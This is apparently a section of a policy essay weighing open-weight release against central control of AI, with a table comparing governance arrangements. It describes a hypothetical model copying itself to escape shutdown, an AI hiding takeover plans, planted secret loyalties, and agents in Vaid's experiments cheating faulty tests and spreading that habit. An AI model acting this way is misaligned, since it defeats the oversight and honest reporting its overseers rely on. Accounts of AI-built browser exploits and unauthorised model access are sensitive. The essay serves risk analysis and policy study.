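But a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but now the work is cheap, which puts people who update late in more danger. Firefox's developers can shorten the delay, but a water company with a control system from 2005 may have nobody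 who knows how to update it. Drago and Laine themselves think old code in such organisations may be the biggest risk.

Building defences first is therefore good advice for both cybersecurity and biology, but it allows earlier release in cybersecurity. Most damage from hacking can be repaired, and open models help defenders as well as attackers, so publishing a capable hacking model after a few months' warning could be reasonable. A pandemic can't be undone and the defences are years away, so the case for withholding models that greatly help people make biological weapons is much stronger, even if it delays useful open models in medicine.

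### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Alexander thinks the world can wait and see. He expects that open weights "probably won't be long-term sustainable" but doesn't campaign against them, because he thinks governments neglect approaching dangers and then react strongly, even excessively, after the first harm. He predicts that criminals will use open models to hack people and do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses, unless defenders cope and no ban is necessary.

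He makes a similar argument about biology. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax letter campaign that would have killed one person will then kill two, and governments will panic and ban everything.

Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts happen at random, at an average of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Suppose there is an average of one serious attempt every two years. If AI takes two years to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, the chance of no warning is e^(−1), or 37%. If it takes one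 year, the chance is 61%.

He replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If there were an average of two attempts a year, the chance of a year without one would fall to 14%. He also thinks that hacking alone would alarm governments enough. Both replies have some force, but an attempt is a warning only if people notice it and learn that AI was involved. The authorities might learn nothing about AI from a failed attack by someone using a model on a private laptop.

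His argument also depends on which models people have already downloaded when the warning comes, because a ban would stop new releases but leave the old ones in circulation. That would be tolerable if the first deaths came soon after models became slightly dangerous, since few people have the computing power to improve a released model much further. The ban would come far too late if very dangerous models had been available for a year before anyone used them to cause harm.

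Alexander is probably right that there will be plenty of warning about hacking, where attacks happen every day. The Hugging Face break-in was an early warning, but it did not lead to a ban on open models, perhaps because a closed model was responsible and nobody died. For biology, however, he is relying on luck, and he partly admits this by ending his essay with an apology in case he turns out to have helped destroy the world.

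His forecast should also worry supporters of personal AI who find it comforting, because he counts on the same panic that Drago and Laine fear. A government that banned open models in a hurry would probably not spare the harmless ones people use to check the news.

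## The objection that widely spread AI escapes human control

Distributing AI could also end in disaster even if every owner meant well. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that neither its maker nor its user chose, and people lose control of it when they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. People could also lose control gradually, if competition pushed them to leave more and more decisions to AI systems that did exactly as they were told.

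### A fault that nobody can recall

Suppose researchers discover that a popular model, when running a long task unsupervised, copies itself to other computers so that nobody can shut it down. If the model is open-weight, its maker can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Many owners will never see a warning, and some will keep the faulty version because it works better than the corrected one.

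The essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* points out that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who takes at least basic precautions. In 2024, its author asked several researchers why they worried less about open models. They most often answered that any danger would appear first in the more capable closed models, which would give the world time to stop releasing open ones. The author doubts this because a company might keep quiet about an alarming result, and researchers don't agree on what would count as alarming. Also, if even one company kept releasing powerful open models, the danger would be roughly the same as if they all did.

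This argument applies mainly to open models near the frontier. A runaway copy of a laptop model would probably be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe, because people could use more capable systems to deal with it. But laptop models have been matching frontier models within about a year, so what counts as a harmless laptop model keeps changing.

### More owners, more chances of a mistake

Suppose that each actor with a dangerous system has a 1% chance each year of losing control of it, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* actors loses control in a given year is

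1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 3% for three actors and 63% for 100.

The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. If all 100 actors run the same model, and the risk comes entirely from a flaw that would make every copy fail at once, the total risk stays at 1%. If half of each actor's risk comes from such a flaw and half from the actor's own carelessness, the total is about 40%.

Owners also differ in how careful they are. If 99 careful owners each carry a 0.01% risk and one reckless owner carries a 20% risk, the combined risk is about 21%, nearly all of it from the reckless owner. A regulator could refuse that person a licence but couldn't stop them from downloading a model file.

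Competition may also raise the risk that each developer takes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between companies to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company in the model divides its resources between speed and safety, and it puts a larger share into speed when there are more companies. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

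*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only the leader's progress creates danger, so a company that is behind adds no risk. But competition can still make the leader take risks that a monopolist would not. Suppose that another step forward would permanently raise a company's profits by 3%, even if its rival stood still, but carry a 2% chance of ending them for good. The company will take the step whatever its rival does, because 0.98 × 1.03 is slightly more than 1. A monopolist might gain only 1% from the same step and would stop. Once the risk outweighs even the competitor's larger gain, each company would rather stop, provided that the other does too. If each can see at once when the other has stopped, neither will go beyond that point. If they find out too slowly, or don't trust each other to be rational, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

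On these assumptions, one more serious competitor at the frontier could add much more danger than a hundred people running last year's AI at home, who add almost none. Both models are about companies that develop AI, so they are a better argument against having many frontier developers than against having many owners.

### Giving decisions away

Competition could also cause people to lose their influence without any AI misbehaving. Two furniture importers might each have a loyal and obedient assistant. One lets the assistant set prices and sign contracts overnight. The other reads every contract first, but she loses orders to her faster rival and eventually stops. Either could take the decisions back, but would lose business by doing so. If the same thing happened in hiring, lending and government, people could end up formally in charge of a society they no longer directed. Kulveit and colleagues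 call this gradual disempowerment.

User alignment doesn't prevent this, since both assistants do what their owners want. Wider distribution might even speed it up, because an importer has less time to read when all its competitors have capable assistants.

To keep people in control, Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that developers should build tools that do part of a job and leave a person to direct the work, as a chief executive directs employees who are better than she is at every task. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and holding top executive posts. They concede that fully independent agents may be more competitive in the long run. Under the ban, people would still have to sign contracts, but they could do so without reading them.

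Competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI, and central control would remove that pressure only if it covered every competitor. A government that ran its country's only AI project would still be competing with other governments, and might hand military decisions to AI to keep up with them.

### How cheating spreads among agents

There is better evidence on how misbehaviour spreads when AI agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, which the agent's instructions forbade.

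Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code which passed the tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

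Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents had more effect when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but ended at 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

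These agents were breaking a rule to pass a test, not seeking power, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But when agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

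An assistant that works alone on its owner's laptop would be less exposed than an agent in a company's team, because it wouldn't normally see how other people's assistants got their work accepted. It would lose that advantage if it shared code with them or read the same forum. Owners would also find it hard to warn every other owner's assistant in time.

### Whether rivals would help

Supporters of distribution can reply that central developers haven't solved the problem of controlling AI either. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights aren't undermining control that big companies already have. MIRI (2025), a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), thinks that even if the world moved all frontier development into one tightly controlled international project, by far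 the most likely outcome would be that everyone dies. This is a good reason not to trust a central project blindly, but it doesn't make distribution any safer.

Alexander adds that if companies learn to align their closed models, their lead of about six months over open ones would give them time to prepare. He is willing to wait for a hacking disaster before restricting open models, but he wouldn't wait for a takeover attempt by a superintelligent AI, because such an AI would try to hide its plans until it was sure to win.

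Drago and Laine argue that a misaligned AI would be less dangerous if it had rivals, because it would find it harder to take over a world in which banks, armies and ordinary people had capable AI of their own. In the earlier calculation, if 100 owners each have a 1% risk of an incident, other people's AI would have to contain about 97% of incidents to bring the total risk down to 3%, the figure for three owners whose incidents nobody could contain. That would be hard to achieve, though most failures by people with small models would be easy to contain.

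Drago and Laine's argument depends on how fast AI improves itself. They accept that if a rogue AI could make itself enormously powerful very quickly, the priority would be to prevent anyone from ever creating one. If AI doubles in ability every year, a system with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival, and several rivals together might stop it. The same lead makes it 64 times as capable if AI doubles in ability every month, and its rivals probably couldn't stop it.

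Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects something closer to the fast case. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* criticises such forecasts for leaving out open models. In the comments on that essay, Kokotajlo argued, without much confidence, that open models a year behind the leading ones would hardly matter by then, because an "army of superintelligences" would detect and stop any terrorists who used them. If he is right, open models would also be too weak to protect anyone from whoever commanded that army. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 essay, objects that his answer assumes something like worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, and that no government could set this up in time.

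Rival systems might also cooperate with each other instead of with people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that a group of agents could acquire enough power to outcompete the rest of the market and resist correction.

A variety of systems should help if they fail in different ways. Vaid's results give this some support, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. A team that included such a model might be harder to corrupt, but nobody knows, because Vaid's large networks consisted of copies of a single model. Many owners don't guarantee variety, since they may all run the same few models, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

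### An open network or a single project

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes the most developed case for decentralised AGI in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He argues that if AGI can run on scattered, ordinary hardware, no government will be able to contain it, and people can choose only which kind of decentralised AI to build. His own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and can run across many ordinary computers that no single party owns. He doesn't defend simply publishing a model's weights, because anyone could retrain a copy for harmful purposes.

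He thinks a shared network would be the safest kind. Outsiders could follow its reasoning step by step, which they can't do with today's models. Its intelligence would depend on knowledge and cooperation across the whole network, so a stolen piece would be much weaker. The network would improve faster as more people joined, which would keep it ahead of hostile copies. Because many participants would govern it, no company or state could turn it to its own purposes.

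In a sequel, Goertzel proposes to protect the part of the AI that chooses each next step of reasoning by splitting it into encrypted shares on many machines. The machines would work out each step together without any of them holding the whole, so there would be no complete file to steal. But he admits that someone could train an imitation by watching the network's outputs for long enough, and that the network would be vulnerable in its early days. He also accepts that wealthy participants might capture the network's governance, and that a much weaker AI might be enough to design a bioweapon.

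Even if all this worked, it wouldn't be personal AI in the strict sense, because each participant would run part of an AI that they controlled only collectively. If the network were misaligned, the features that stop a government from switching it off would also make it harder for anyone else to do so.

The case for a single careful project starts from the problem of developers racing each other. A developer with no competitors could spend as long as it needed on safety and pause when its systems became dangerous. It could concentrate its security on one set of weights and correct every copy if it found a fault. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist stops before competing companies do, which supports this case. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public project could encourage private companies to be more careful even if it left them in the race.

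A real project might be less careful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a US congressional commission that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A Western project would also have a Chinese rival, which *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests would speed up in response. Forethought's researchers tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. For example, with no competing developers, few outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty in the project's AI. The researchers add that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

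Goertzel and the supporters of a single project disagree about whether building dangerous AI will require huge data centres. If it will, governments can find the data centres and limit who uses them, so a single project is possible and Goertzel is wrong to think nobody can keep AGI locked up. If ordinary computers are enough, somebody else could build the same AI in a warehouse, however careful the single project was.

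For now, the evidence on this point favours the supporters of a single project. Covenant-72B, which contributors trained together over the internet, used about 200 times less compute than leading frontier models are thought to need. Goertzel claims only that his team is "not far" from outperforming today's leading models in some respects. But some improvements are cheap once a model exists. A commenter in the discussion with Kokotajlo cited a small open model that became competitive with frontier models at high school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training. If much of AI's future progress came from extra training like this, a single project could keep its monopoly only if governments inspected data centres and also controlled what people did with models they had already downloaded.

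## Arrangements between open release and central control

Developers and governments have options between publishing every model and running a single controlled project. They can vary which models they release, when, to whom and with what duties attached. They have tried some of these arrangements, while others are only proposals.

### Release by tier or by date

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide model by model whether to publish weights, and to publish only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

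*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download the lowest-tier models, which are meant for learning, and use them anonymously. Users of the middle tier, meant for research and business, would have to register and accept closer monitoring as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the top tier, frontier models, through a service that keeps full records. An independent body would rate each system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record. A system's highest rating on any of these would decide its tier, so a model of modest capability that could acquire resources and start other agents by itself might be placed in the top tier.

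Most people could then keep only a deliberately limited model, and whoever assigned the tiers would have considerable power. The proposal lists persuasion among the dangerous abilities to test for, and mass communication among the high-stakes fields. A government that captured the independent body could therefore restrict the assistants people use to discuss politics and present the restriction as a safety measure.

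A developer can also publish a model after a delay. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first considered too dangerous to release in full. The large-scale harm it had feared did not follow, as Singh notes in ProMarket. A delay helps defenders only until someone else publishes an equally capable model.

### Project Glasswing

The hardest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software,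 so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. This is good evidence that the head start was useful, although the figure doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and Anthropic says that checking and repairing them has become the bottleneck. The company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

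Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic had also published its successes without the rate of false alarms, so outsiders couldn't judge how dangerous its model was. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models, though confirming a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, as well as funded access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices.

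Singh objects on competition grounds. Google could secure its browser with Mythos while its rivals waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Singh suggests that the partners ask the Department of Justice to review the arrangement, as medical suppliers did during the Covid pandemic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was similarly vetting users of its own less restricted model.

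The government also had influence. The White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it.

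Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In June it released Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker one. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users about the switch when the filters flagged them as possibly using the answers to train another model. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A host could use hidden switches for cultural steering, although this one affected the quality of answers and not their politics.

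Since August, some business customers have been able to get code scans and suggested repairs from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October the company began moving Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

Glasswing looks justified as a way to gain some months for repairs. The critics have a stronger case about who chose the members, because an independent body could have made that choice without giving the model to anyone more dangerous. Anthropic itself wrote that such a body might be the "ideal home" for this work in the medium term. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, sets out what that body would need: independent experts, every frontier developer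 as a member, real consequences for staying out, and a regulator, insurer or court to back its judgements. If a company joined and then broke the rules, the Federal Trade Commission could already treat that as deceiving the public. The essay also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel whose competitors have to beg for licences.

### A right to adapt closed models

Glasswing restricted who could use a model that only Anthropic could change. Under Greenblatt's proposed law on fine-tuning access, a consumers' association could train a leading model to serve shoppers, sell that version, and compete with other firms to offer the version most loyal to its users. To stop AI companies from degrading this access, inspectors would check it, or the companies would deposit their model weights with several secure third parties that would run the service. Safeguards against bioweapons and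 similar misuse would remain, but the AI companies would otherwise lose most of their power to set customers' terms.

Greenblatt compares this to rules that make telephone companies open their networks to competitors. He prefers it to open weights, which he thinks would struggle to compete and would be very dangerous at high levels of capability. The nearest project he mentions, NDIF, gives researchers deep access to models mainly for study, so nobody has yet tested his idea at the frontier.

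He also hopes that everyone will have an AI representative that warns them, for example, when voters are about to lose control of their government. One commenter on his post imagined having a GPT-4-level representative while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better model, and expected those copies to talk the representative into whatever the government wanted. Another predicted that the government would insist on loyalty to the law first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law.

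### Hosting that users can check

In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Alex Komoroske calls for a "Private Intelligence" that works only for its user and runs on shared computers, but is as private as software on the user's own device. Existing hardware can let users check part of that promise. The server's processor keeps the user's data in a sealed area that the host's staff can't normally read. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a number that changes if anyone alters a single line, and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The user's device sends data only if this fingerprint matches that of a published version, which outside experts can inspect. Apple has run part of its AI service in roughly this way since 2024.

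If the fingerprint also covers the weights and the system prompt, a host can't secretly swap the model or add an instruction to play down a minister's bribe. But the check can't reveal a slant that the maker trained into the model. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from such processors with cheap equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which a host or a police force could easily get.

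This kind of privacy makes misuse harder to catch. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. A host that couldn't read conversations could still run a filter inside the sealed area, but its staff couldn't investigate a suspicious pattern across several accounts.

### Duties of loyalty

Where users can't check what a host does, the law could penalise disloyalty. Lawyers and trustees already owe their clients loyalty, so they may not secretly serve a conflicting interest. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data. The Data Care Act, a US bill introduced in 2018, would have imposed such duties on online services, but it did not become law.

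Such a duty would forbid the host of an AI assistant from taking secret payments to favour certain sellers. Shoppers would rarely notice a breach, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the assistant's hidden instructions and training. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users.

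A host's duty to its users would do little to protect them from government steering. Just as a lawyer has to obey a court order, a host would have to obey a lawful order to change its assistant. Legislators could require the host to tell users about such orders, but they could repeal that requirement when it became inconvenient.

### Public models

The independence of a publicly funded model such as Apertus depends on who appoints its managers and renews its funding. Poland's public television illustrates the risk. In 2016 a law let a government minister appoint and dismiss the broadcaster's managers, and its news programmes soon favoured the governing party.

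A public model would be harder to capture if its funding lasted longer than one parliament, several institutions appointed its board, and its managers had to publish every request from ministers. Users who distrusted a new version could also keep running the previous one, a protection that television viewers lack.

### Chalmers on local power

Control by local groups has its own dangers. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers criticises activists who want to transfer authority over AI to the communities it affects. He asks who would define those communities, and how they would stop an organised minority from taking over. He writes that the people who attend design meetings are usually activists, academics and professional participants.

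He takes his main argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who visited the United States in 1831. Tocqueville saw that a democratic community can be decentralised and still unfree, because its members press one another to conform. For example, a religious community could give up commercial chatbots and run a shared assistant on its own server. The elders could instruct it never to discuss leaving the faith, and anyone who used a different assistant would lose their friends. No company or government would have steered these people, but they would be no freer than before. A national law that let every member use another assistant and take their data with them would protect the members by restricting the elders.

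Chalmers therefore wants no state, company or community to have complete authority over any part of life. His model is the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, while a tribunal that has met outside Valencia Cathedral for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. In AI, doctors' organisations could set rules for medical systems, and insurers could charge more to clinics that ignored them. Governments would handle larger tasks, such as securing the weights of frontier models and limiting dangerous capabilities.

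Chalmers concedes that none of this would end the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. A reader of the essay added that the farmers Ostrom studied wanted their water to last, whereas taxi drivers might call a self-driving car unsafe to save their jobs. Professional bodies would need limits too, which fits Chalmers's principle. His scheme is harder to apply to politics, because no profession has the expertise to decide how an assistant should discuss an election.

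### Safeguards within companies and governments

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, in Forethought's paper on coups, several safeguards that don't require individuals to own anything. They want AI companies to publish rules for how their models behave, including rules that require models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish general rules of this kind, but outsiders also need to test whether the models follow them.

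The wording matters most for weapons. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes American plans to update the rules on autonomous weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". A robot trained only to respect that chain might obey a commander planning a coup. Forethought's researchers would also bar any one person from directing enough military AI to carry out a coup.

Under one proposal, independent auditors would search for secret loyalties with access to a model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the full history of changes to its code. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that no executive could plant a loyalty alone. The developer would also store a fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, to expose later tampering. Auditors have found planted objectives in experiments, but a company whose AI was far ahead of the auditors'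 own might still hide a secret loyalty from them.

Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI couldn't affect every system and the AIs could monitor one another. The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025. Its later dispute with Anthropic showed that a government with several suppliers can punish one that refuses a request and turn to the others. The arrangement therefore gives citizens less protection against the state than it gives the state against its suppliers.

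Forethought's researchers would vary access to frontier AI by capability. Very few bodies would have AI for designing weapons, while tools for political strategy would go to every party and even to foreign governments. Hacking tools would go first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gave such people access first, but Anthropic ran the programme itself. Its members reportedly came to include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

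A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. The researchers reply that one person acting alone can't cancel a contract's technical limits or a legislature's oversight, and that safeguards are harder to abolish once people understand what they are for.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table rates each arrangement on four tests, with immediate open release for comparison.

| Arrangement | Resists steering by the maker? | Resists steering by the government? | Contains dangerous capabilities? | Can the user keep it if others object? |
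|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tiered release | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Lower tiers only |
| Delayed release | Partly | Partly | During the delay | After the delay |
| Restricted release, as in Glasswing | No | No | Mostly, for some months | No |
| Right to adapt closed models | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Checkable private hosting | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
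| Duty of loyalty | Partly | No | No effect | No |
| Public open-weight model | Mostly | Partly | Only if the model is modest | Yes |
| Institutional safeguards | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No |

The evidence suggests that a right to adapt a model would, at best, protect users from most of its maker's steering, because retraining doesn't reliably remove a loyalty that nobody has found. If third parties held the weights, the maker alone couldn't take an adapted model away from users, but a government could by ordering all the holders to stop providing it, unless some were abroad.

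Private hosting is rated "partly" for protection against the government because it mainly protects users from secret orders. A government could still openly order the host to change the assistant or shut it down, but users would know and could look for another.

Glasswing's two failures on steering reflect what would happen if companies released general assistants in the same way. Everyone would need the company's permission, and probably the government's, to use them. The failures may seem unfair, since Glasswing's members used Mythos to find software flaws and not to follow the news.

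Institutional safeguards contain dangerous abilities slightly less well than total secrecy would, because every auditor or legislator with access could leak or misuse them. Forethought's researchers accept that risk because they think it is much more dangerous for one person or company to have such abilities alone.

The last two tests conflict, because if users can always keep a model, so can criminals. Tiered release comes closest to satisfying both, since it lets people keep the harmless models and withholds the dangerous ones. But it depends on testers who can tell the two apart before release and who are free from government and company control.
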